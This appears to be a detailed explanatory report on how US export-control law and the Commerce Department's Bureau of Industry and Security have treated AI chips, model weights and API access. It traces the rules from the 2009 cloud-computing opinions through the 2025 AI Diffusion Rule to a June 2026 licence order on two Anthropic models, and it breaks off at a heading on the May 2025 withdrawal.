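# US export controls on frontier AI models under Biden and Trump: who decides and which legal powers they use

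## How US export controls work and who runs them

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department issued the order in a private letter under export-control law. It had previously applied that law to things like machine tools, chemicals and computer chips, but never to the use of an AI model. Anthropic could not readily tell foreign users from American ones, and it switched both models off for everyone. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what the law counts as an export and who normally decides.

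### From the statute to the control list

Export controls are government limits on what may leave a country and who may receive it. In the United States, the State Department licenses most weapons under separate rules, while the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The section of ECRA that grants the core power, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, provides that the president "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. It also covers some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as work on missiles or for foreign intelligence services. And it directs the president to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons, whether inside or outside the United States.

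The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* names the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence as officials on whom the president must rely. Congress put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the licensing procedure, but required that other agencies take part where appropriate and that the government decide quickly and tell applicants why it refused them. Congress also banned fees and expressed a nonbinding hope that decisions would generally take 30 days. A separate U.S. Code *Statement of policy* says the government should use export controls only after fully considering the economic effects and only as far as necessary.

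The Secretary delegates these powers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within Commerce. BIS exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to its 2024 rule on penalties.

An exporter must first establish whether an item, which can be a commodity, software or technology, is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734* defines this scope very broadly. It covers everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers some foreign-made goods, if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value (generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations) or if a foreign factory made them with certain American technology or equipment. BIS excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, ordinary university teaching, and whatever another department controls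 exclusively.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. A ballpoint pen made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, for example, but its maker can sell it to almost anyone. Whether an item needs a licence depends largely on its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that places it on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Part 772*, the chapter of definitions, divides the list into ten categories, from nuclear materials to spacecraft, and each category into five groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software, and technology. The code 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 for certain AI models, puts them in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology). BIS could have put the models in group D (software). The choice matters because the rules on sharing items with foreigners inside the United States are stricter for technology than for most software.

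Each ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism, and the exporter checks those reasons against the country of destination. Items that are not on the list get the label EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. However, the buyer or the intended use can create a licence requirement even for an unlisted item. Part 744 of the EAR, which BIS summarised in *Control Policy* (2024), covers these cases, including sales to companies on the Entity List, a blacklist, and sales of microprocessors to foreign militaries.

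### What counts as an export

Suppose the Ohio factory makes a controlled machine tool instead of pens. Shipping the machine to Germany is an export, which BIS defines as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. E-mailing the drawings there is also an export. If the German buyer sends the machine on to Turkey, that is a reexport. Passing it to another firm in Germany, or putting it to a different use there, is an in-country transfer. The machine remains under US jurisdiction throughout.

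An export can also happen without anything leaving Ohio. If the company shows the drawings to an Indian engineer who works at the plant on a temporary visa, it has made a "deemed export" to India. The definition covers releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and the export is treated as going to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and BIS expressly left out object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

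BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under immigration law, such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. "Foreign national" means the same thing in the EAR. A Canadian programmer working in Seattle on a visa is therefore a foreign person, but would stop being one on getting a green card.

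A deemed export occurs only if the Indian engineer receives technology or source code. Technology means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installing and repairing it. It can pass in any form, including conversation. Technology or source code is "released" when an inspection "reveals" it to a foreign person, or when it is exchanged with them in speech or writing. Reading a machine's drawings may therefore be a release, but walking past the closed machine probably is not, because it reveals little about how to build one. BIS (2016) introduced these definitions partly to bring its vocabulary closer to the State Department's.

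Some newer provisions cover remote access. A company that hands over a password, knowing it will give access to controlled technology, needs the same permission it would need to hand over the technology itself. BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified files abroad as an export if the company protects them with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and keeps them out of certain countries. Access to these files in encrypted form is not a release either. Both rules depend on whether someone can get the technology in readable form. Since December 2024, a software key that lets a customer run a program has carried the same ECCN as the program, whether or not the customer sees its code.

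### An ordinary licence application

Suppose the Ohio company has a buyer in India and finds that the machine needs a licence. It applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the agency has nine days from the day it registers the application to check the classification and ask for missing documents. Within that time it may approve the application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments.

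Referral begins the interagency review. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though each can tell BIS which types it doesn't need to see. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear proliferation, and State on a wider range of concerns, including missile technology and crime control. The regulation still lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a reviewer, although it closed in 1999. A department that wants a denial must cite a basis in both statute and regulation. If a department misses its deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

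When the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 days |
| Review | Defense, Energy and State send recommendations | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, decides | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Officials at assistant-secretary level vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
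| Export Administration Review Board | A board under the Secretary of Commerce votes | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| White House | The president decides | No limit in Part 750 |

The periods before the last row add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application before it goes to the president. Cases can take longer because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, checks on a foreign buyer or seeks assurances from a foreign government. BIS's page on the *Operating Committee (OC)* also describes the 14 days at that stage as an average.

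Each further appeal must also come from a more senior official. Only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can take a case to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can take it to the Review Board. This discourages frivolous objections and leaves a lot of power with the chair of the Operating Committee, who hears the other departments but does not need their votes. The law firm Bass Berry, in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, called the committee an obscure body that can determine whether deals worth billions of dollars succeed or fail.

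If the Ohio company gets a licence, it can use it only for the items, uses and parties in the application, often with conditions. A licence to share technology with a foreign firm normally extends to that firm's regular foreign staff. BIS can revoke any licence without notice. If BIS decides to deny the application, it must write to the company within five days, giving the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as national security permits, any changes that might lead to approval, and the name of an official who can discuss the decision. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal.

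### The officials

The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick in 2026, holds the statutory powers and chairs the Review Board. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, runs BIS. Two assistant secretaries report to the under secretary. The assistant secretary for export administration handles licensing and the rules and chairs the Advisory Committee, while the other handles export enforcement. On the committee, State, Defense and Energy have votes, Justice votes on encryption, and representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend without voting.

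National Security Council staff, who coordinate security policy for the president from the White House, have no seat on either committee as BIS defines them, although a committee may invite other agencies to join a discussion. The staff influence decisions by bringing departments together on policy and conveying what the president wants. On a high-priority matter, this can settle the question before anyone files an application.

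### The is-informed letter

BIS can skip most of this procedure by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for specified transactions. Under a 2001 version of the rules, the agency, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, could already inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" of a licence requirement where it saw an unacceptable risk of nuclear use. Similar clauses now cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain microprocessors, and military and military-intelligence uses.

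The letter takes effect at once. BIS states at the start of Part 744 that even goods already in transit must stop until the company has a licence. The company may apply for one through the usual review, so the letter is not formally a ban. But the company may have to halt an existing business first, and its 90 days begin only after it has applied, whereas an ordinary exporter of a listed item knows the rule in advance and can plan around the wait.

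Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It does not publish them, and has often followed them with a public rule on the same subject. There is a reasonable case for this secrecy. If BIS learns that a customer is buying for a weapons programme, a public announcement would warn the customer and give it time to stock up. But competitors, customers and the public cannot see what the government has required, and the company that receives a letter may have had no chance to object.

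Other departments may have had no chance to object either. Kessler told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). BIS may consult those departments before issuing a letter, but it does not have to, so they have no guaranteed chance to raise the kind of objections that would escalate a disputed licence.

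BIS can issue either a letter or a public export rule without "notice and comment", the usual federal procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. In the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, Congress exempted the functions under ECRA from the rulemaking sections of the Administrative Procedure Act and from the sections under which people ordinarily sue federal agencies. The practical difference is that a public rule is published in the Federal Register, where anyone can read it and dispute its wording. It also normally applies to every company in the same position.

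### Penalties

A company that ignores a licence requirement, whether it comes from the control list or a letter, risks a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation (eCFR, *Part 6—Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's description of the penalties. The dollar figure dates from January 2025. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year, but the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2026), told them in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the old ones because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the necessary price data.

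Wilful violations are crimes. BIS's *Part 764* gives the maximum penalty as a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The rules also cover people who attempt a violation, help with one, or knowingly deal in items after one has occurred. BIS can also issue a denial order, which a large company may fear more than a fine because it can stop the company from exporting or obtaining anything subject to the EAR. Since the civil penalty applies to each violation, an online service with many foreign users would take a serious risk by guessing whether it needs a licence.

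### Model weights and API access

How these rules apply to AI depends on what a foreign user gets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, stored in files that a company can copy like any others. Together with the model's architecture, the design that determines how the numbers combine, they make up the whole working model. Someone who obtains both and has enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the company that made it has no practical way to get it back.

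Most users never get a copy of a model's weights. They use the model through a website or through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. Here, "API access" means both. The user sends a prompt, and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The provider can keep records of the exchange, refuse some requests, or close the account. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because its customers had API access and no copies of the weights.

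A firm that ships a machine tool to Germany has exported the machine. A firm that keeps the machine in Ohio and makes parts to order for German customers has exported parts, and whether it has exported anything controlled depends on the parts. Sending model weights to a server in Germany resembles shipping the machine, because if the weights are a controlled item, this is a transmission out of the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, says that letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work directly with the weights is probably a release of technology.

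API access looks more like making parts to order. The answer crosses the border, but the weights stay where they are, and the user sees neither them nor the source code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The comparison is imperfect because a customer can learn only so much about a machine tool from the parts it makes, whereas someone who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train another model to imitate it. Commerce could therefore argue that access gives away some of the technology itself. Its critics can reply that an answer to a prompt does not "reveal" the model that produced it.

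## Up to 2024: chips are controlled, use of models is not

Before 2026, AI companies had good reason to think that foreigners could use their models without an export licence. BIS had told cloud-computing companies much the same about their services in three letters between 2009 and 2014, and its 2016 definition of "release" supported this view. The Biden administration then put strict controls on the chips used to train and run AI, but through 2024 it did not control the use of models.

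### Three opinions on cloud computing

The three letters were advisory opinions, in which BIS answers a company's question about how the rules apply to its business. BIS publishes some of them with the company's name removed.

In October 2008 a company asked BIS about renting out computing power over the internet, with customers storing data or running programs on the provider's machines. BIS replied in January 2009 that this service was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer a program subject to the EAR, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system, it would be exporting the program or the manuals, but still not the computing power.

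The company also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS said it did not, since the service was outside the EAR. In June 2026, Anthropic could not readily sort its own customers by nationality.

BIS also considered who exports the results of a customer's calculations. It reasoned that the provider is not normally the exporter, because the customer benefits most from sending the results abroad. But a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR reserve that term for someone in the United States. So a customer abroad could normally run a calculation on an American computer and receive the results without anyone being an exporter.

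BIS still requires Americans to get a licence for any service that they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This applies even to services outside the EAR, and "knowing" includes being aware that this is highly probable. A provider therefore could not, without a licence, rent computing power to a customer it knew was designing a nerve agent.

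In January 2011 BIS said that cloud providers, because they were not exporters, did not need deemed-export licences for their foreign network administrators, who might see controlled technology in customers' files. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they are an exporter in the usual sense. The objection seems right, since a deemed export never depends on anything crossing a border.

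Under the 2011 opinion, if neither the provider nor its administrator was exporting, only the customer could be responsible, as the lawyer Alexandra López-Casero (2011) pointed out in *The export control implications of cloud computing*. She advised customers to make sure that providers kept foreign administrators away from controlled files. BIS's answer covered only technology that customers had put on the system, so it did not permit providers to show their own controlled technology to foreign employees.

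By 2014 cloud companies were renting out programs as well as computing power. One company asked BIS whether the 2009 answer also covered online stores where customers use an application on the provider's servers without downloading it. It also asked about foreign governments using certain encryption software this way. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) said that no software was exported, since the user only sends in data and gets processed data back. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user was a foreign government.

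This description also fits chatbot use fairly well. However, BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. Perhaps it was thinking of a server that sends controlled drawings to a user abroad. The caveat matters more for AI than for most programs, because a model can give users technical information they did not already have.

Lawyers told their clients about the three opinions. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) wrote that the latest one completed the guidance on how providers could legally serve customers abroad without export authorisation. Morgan Lewis (2014), a law firm, agreed that purely cloud-based services were generally exempt, but warned that some common practices could bring a provider back under the rules. Companies relied widely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department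 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The opinions were weaker than a regulation, though. Heads of a BIS division signed the 2009 and 2014 letters, and the 2009 letter included a warning that different facts might lead to different obligations. The facts are somewhat different for AI, because the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company supplies the model itself and can usually read the prompts.

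### The 2016 definition of release

BIS revised the regulations' basic terms in 2016, partly to deal with cloud computing. In the explanation accompanying *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it said that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. For example, if a company keeps controlled drawings in a folder that a foreign employee could open, it has not released them to the employee until the employee opens the folder and reads them.

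Three commenters worried that the definition itself did not make this clear enough, and said BIS should specify that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology. BIS replied that its intent was clear and that more words would only complicate the text. The statement about potential access therefore appears only in the explanation, not in the regulation, but critics of the June 2026 order later quoted it.

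The State Department's rules for weapons cover services directly related to a weapon, such as training a foreign army to use it. BIS explained that the EAR, by contrast, generally cover only goods, software and technology. It gave two exceptions, the bans on knowingly helping with certain weapons and on servicing items involved in a violation. Otherwise, a company providing a service had to ask only whether it was also exporting an item.

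Under the 2016 rule, if a hacker breaks into a database and copies controlled drawings, BIS treats the hacker as the person who caused the release. The owner is liable only if it was complicit, for example by putting the drawings there knowing that the hacker would take them. By the same logic, a thief who copied a controlled AI model would be responsible for releasing it, and the company that made the model generally would not.

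### Limiting China's computing power

The Biden administration based its approach to AI on the belief that China would struggle to build the most capable systems without large numbers of advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia designed the best chips. Chips are also easier to control than models because a company has to ship them and a buyer cannot copy them like files.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on October 7, required licences for sending certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS said it would refuse most applications. The rule also restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. BIS said China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The agency wanted to limit China's ability to obtain these chips or develop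 AI for such purposes.

BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement for advanced chips, so a Chinese engineer working for a chip designer in California did not need a licence under it, although other rules might still apply. The June 2026 order, by contrast, covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

A year later BIS linked the chip controls to AI models more directly. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS also expanded the chip controls to make them harder to avoid. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS added a measure of "performance density" to stop companies working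 around the old limits. It also extended the licence requirement to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were buying.

This still left a large gap, because a Chinese developer that could not buy the best American chips could often rent time on them in, for example, a Virginia data centre, without the chips leaving the United States. Covington noted that BIS had put no restrictions on companies that rent out computing infrastructure, although it had asked the public for ideas on how to regulate them. Baker McKenzie (2023) reported that BIS was particularly interested in customers who might use cloud access to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, but it was still pending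 in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

### From private letters to public rules

The 2022 chip controls began as private letters. The Commerce Department first wrote to three American makers of chipmaking equipment, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, telling them to get licences before selling equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. In August it extended the controls to the chips themselves.

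On August 26, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered larger systems containing the chips, according to the company's filing to financial regulators, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia said it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The government also told AMD, Nvidia's main rival, to stop sending its MI250 chip to China, but AMD could keep selling the MI100 there.

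The government did not formally announce the restrictions. The public learned of them from Nvidia and AMD, as Grady McGregor (2022) described in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. The government had told Nvidia that it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese and Russian military equipment. Chinese customers could apply for exemptions, but the government had not assured Nvidia that it would grant them. Nvidia's shares fell 6.5 per cent in after-hours trading.

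The letters to Nvidia and AMD did not stop Intel or the startup Cerebras, which were trying to sell chips in the same market. In September a senior Commerce official said the department generally tried to turn restrictions in such letters into regulations, according to Fox Business' *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (2022). BIS issued its rule in October, six weeks after the letter to Nvidia.

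Clete Willems, a trade official in the first Trump administration, gave another reason for preferring rules. The United States wanted its allies to adopt similar controls so that their companies would not take over the sales US companies lost, and allies can copy a published regulation much more easily than a series of private letters.

BIS published the rule as an "interim final rule", so much of it took effect before the public could comment. BIS also decided against using the procedure that Congress had created for emerging technologies, because that would have required a comment period first. It argued that if companies had been given six months' warning, Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile equipment. One commenter complained that BIS did not seem ready to explain the rule when it came out.

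But because BIS published the rules, it had to answer its critics. It received 43 relevant comments, responded to them in the 2023 rules and simplified the calculation that determined which chips were controlled. BIS's is-informed letters are private, so even Congress may have to ask for them. In November 2022 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) requested all the letters about the new licence requirements. The committee was already worried about enforcement because it had found that BIS denied less than 1 per cent of licences involving Huawei and SMIC, two blacklisted Chinese companies, in one six-month period.

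Commerce had therefore set a precedent for acting first by letter and publishing a rule afterwards, but only for physical products going to named countries. Nvidia could still sell the A100 in Germany, and nobody needed a licence to use one.

### The Biden administration's decision-makers

National Security Council staff coordinated technology policy from the White House, while Commerce wrote and issued the rules. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, ran the council's technology and national security staff. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the broad aim in a speech three weeks before the October 2022 rule. He said that staying a few generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough in certain technologies, including advanced chips, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

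At Commerce, Gina Raimondo was secretary, Alan Estevez was the under secretary in charge of BIS, and Thea Kendler was assistant secretary for export administration. Estevez and Kendler presented the 2022 rule to the public, according to BIS's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022). Some advisers worked at both the National Security Council and Commerce. Saif Khan, for example, moved from the council to become Raimondo's senior adviser on critical and emerging technologies.

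The rules reveal little about who won which argument. BIS said only that the 2022 controls followed "extensive United States government consideration". It is clear who was legally responsible for the controls, but harder to tell how much of their content came from the White House.

### Reporting on models and identifying cloud customers

The administration imposed one duty on developers of powerful models and proposed another for cloud companies. Neither relied on ECRA or required a licence to use a model.

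The first came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It told Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very powerful models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, including the power to collect information. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

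Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a level that few if any models had reached. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because they might help someone make a biological weapon. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Raimondo had to consult the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence on later changes to the thresholds.

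These were reporting duties. A company that reported a dangerous test result did not need permission to release the model, at home or abroad. The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce was already requiring developers to report. In September BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

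The other measure targeted the gap in the chip controls. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and require their foreign resellers to do the same. They would also have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then restrict particular customers, or customers from particular countries.

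The proposal drew on Biden's order and on one that Trump had signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office. Both orders used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Because the proposal relied on this separate law, BIS could make providers find out who was renting their computing power and still maintain, as in its 2009 advisory opinion, that renting it out was not an export.

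The proposal applied to infrastructure on which customers can run software they choose, so a Chinese company renting thousands of chips to train a model would have had to identify itself. It would not have covered ordinary chatbot use, such as someone in China asking an American model for help with an essay. BIS took comments until April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. In Biden's last week in office, BIS used its export powers on AI models for the first time, in the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled the weights of certain models but not API access.

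## January to May 2025: a control on model weights is issued and withdrawn

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS put AI models on the Commerce Control List for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to any country. The rule also extended the controls on advanced chips to the whole world.

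BIS issued the rule under ECRA, the ordinary export-control statute. It said it had spent a year studying the question with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. The White House announced the rule in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argued that the United States should not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

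The rule took effect at once, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The Trump administration therefore had to decide whether to enforce the rule, and announced on May 13 that it would not.

### Which models the control covered

The new code, ECCN 4E091, covered a model's parameters (its weights and any other values learned in training) if training it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 order on reporting had used the same number. BIS counted operations used for fine-tuning and other later training, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

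Developers can estimate the total number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Roughly two of the six are used to run the text through the model, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which exceeds the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about a third of the threshold. But the smaller model would also exceed the threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens, because the threshold applies to the number of training operations, not the size of the model.

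### Published and fine-tuned models

BIS did not control published weights, however powerful the model. A developer could post them on a public website without a licence.

BIS also excluded from 4E091 any unpublished model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a range of widely used benchmarks, so the threshold could rise. If someone published a model so good that matching it would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the trillion-parameter model in the example would no longer need a licence. BIS did not limit the comparison to American models, so a Chinese developer could in principle free American models from control by publishing a better one.

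A developer could judge for itself whether its model qualified, using BIS's guidance or a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce body that tested models. It could also ask BIS to decide.

Fine-tuning was a harder case, because a company might take published weights, train them further and keep the result private. BIS left the new weights uncontrolled if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could add 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a generous allowance that is about twice what it would take to train the 400-billion-parameter model from scratch.

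### Who could receive controlled weights

The licence requirement covered every destination, but many transfers would not have needed an application because BIS created a licence exception, a standing permission, for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places. The 18 were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy.

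These companies could receive controlled weights in almost any country, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. An American developer could copy its weights to its own data centre in Brazil, for example. But the Paris office of an Indian company could not use the exception, because its parent was based in India, which was not a listed country.

The exception had strict security conditions, most of which appear in the regulatory text reproduced as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. A data centre holding the weights could not have windows in its main server areas. It needed either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to keep the weights on machines it did not share with other organisations, and vet anyone who could enter the data centre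 unescorted. People who had worked for the Chinese government or military were not supposed to get unescorted access. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these conditions.

Most other recipients needed a licence and could expect a refusal. BIS said in one part of its explanation that it would presume denial for every application involving controlled weights, but in another that it would presume approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself, which is what counts legally, applies the presumption of denial only to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the listed countries. A British company that could not meet the security conditions would therefore have needed a licence but would not have faced a presumption of denial.

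BIS also made an exception for deemed exports, so the new requirement did not oblige companies from the listed countries to get a licence before sharing weights with permanent regular employees of any nationality. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at Anthropic in San Francisco, for example, could have worked with the weights of a controlled model. The June 2026 order was stricter about Anthropic's own staff, even though it concerned access to models and not just their weights.

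### Weights trained abroad or on rented computers

The United States already claimed jurisdiction over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS extended this claim to AI by treating a data centre as a factory and model weights as its product. Weights above the threshold came under US jurisdiction if a foreign data centre produced them with chips or servers subject to certain US controls. BIS said many foreign companies that were training advanced models, or planning to, used such equipment.

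A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a sufficiently large model on controlled Nvidia chips would need a US licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, or even to another Emirati company. It could not avoid this by finishing the training on uncontrolled chips or by compressing the weights, because BIS also applied the control to modified versions. But it could publish the weights openly without a licence.

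BIS also addressed foreign companies that rented chips in the United States. If an American cloud provider helped train a controlled model for a company from outside the listed countries, BIS advised it to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise the provider might be helping with a violation. The licence would be for the weights, so BIS did not have to abandon its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export.

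### What the rule provided on API access

BIS said the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access through applications and APIs. The agency had focused the rule on where weights and large groups of chips were located, so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models. In BIS's view, this would give them the benefits of AI while reducing the risk to national security.

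However, BIS did not rule out treating API access as an export. It left the existing definitions and its 2014 opinion on online software unchanged, and it left room for later restrictions. Its conditions for approved data-centre operators, which could receive large numbers of chips, said that they were free to provide API access and that this would be restricted only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States.

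Because an interface might leak the weights, BIS's security conditions required operators to limit how quickly information could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to them. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow API and protect it against extraction attacks. BIS was thus willing to let foreigners use a controlled model without individual licences if the company holding the weights protected them.

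### BIS's reasons

BIS focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Outsiders can often find a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents or work them out themselves. But they need thousands of advanced chips and several months or more to train comparable weights. Controls on chips could make that training harder for China, but would do little good if Chinese developers could copy American weights.

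BIS was also worried about theft. It warned that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might gain permanent access to everything the model could do, such as helping with a biological weapon. BIS added cyberattacks to the military and surveillance uses it had cited for the chip controls. It justified the presumption of denial by arguing that even one diversion could be extremely dangerous.

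BIS chose the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations partly because it thought controlling models below that level would be ineffective. It said that companies were already storing such models around the world and that foreign developers offered their own. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability because, for a given design, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. But designs and training methods also improve, and BIS noted that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability from the same computation. As this continued, models below the threshold could become as dangerous as the ones BIS had meant to control. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

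BIS's exclusion of published weights was harder to reconcile with its concern about terrorists, who can download such weights. BIS replied that it knew of no published model above the threshold, and that the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones. It added that small companies had used open models to build translation programs, for example, and that independent researchers could study the models' risks. BIS concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". This was reasonable in January 2025, but it would become harder to defend if someone published a much more dangerous model.

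### The industry's objections

Many American technology companies had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm their business, according to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Nvidia opposed the rule when BIS announced it, Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described opposition from chip and AI executives and from European Union officials. The EU had reason to object, since only 10 of its 27 members were on the list of favoured countries, which left out Poland, among others.

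The worldwide chip controls probably mattered more to Nvidia, which makes its money from chips, than the control on weights. The weights control affected far fewer companies, and they could still sell API access abroad and send weights to their own secure data centres in most countries. It would have been a more serious problem for a developer that wanted to give its weights to a foreign company, such as one in India, to run on that company's computers.

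BIS received 67 comments on the rule, according to the rule's Federal Register record. It normally responds to comments in a later rule, as it did for the chip controls in 2023, but by then the new administration had decided to abandon the framework.

### The May 2025 announcement

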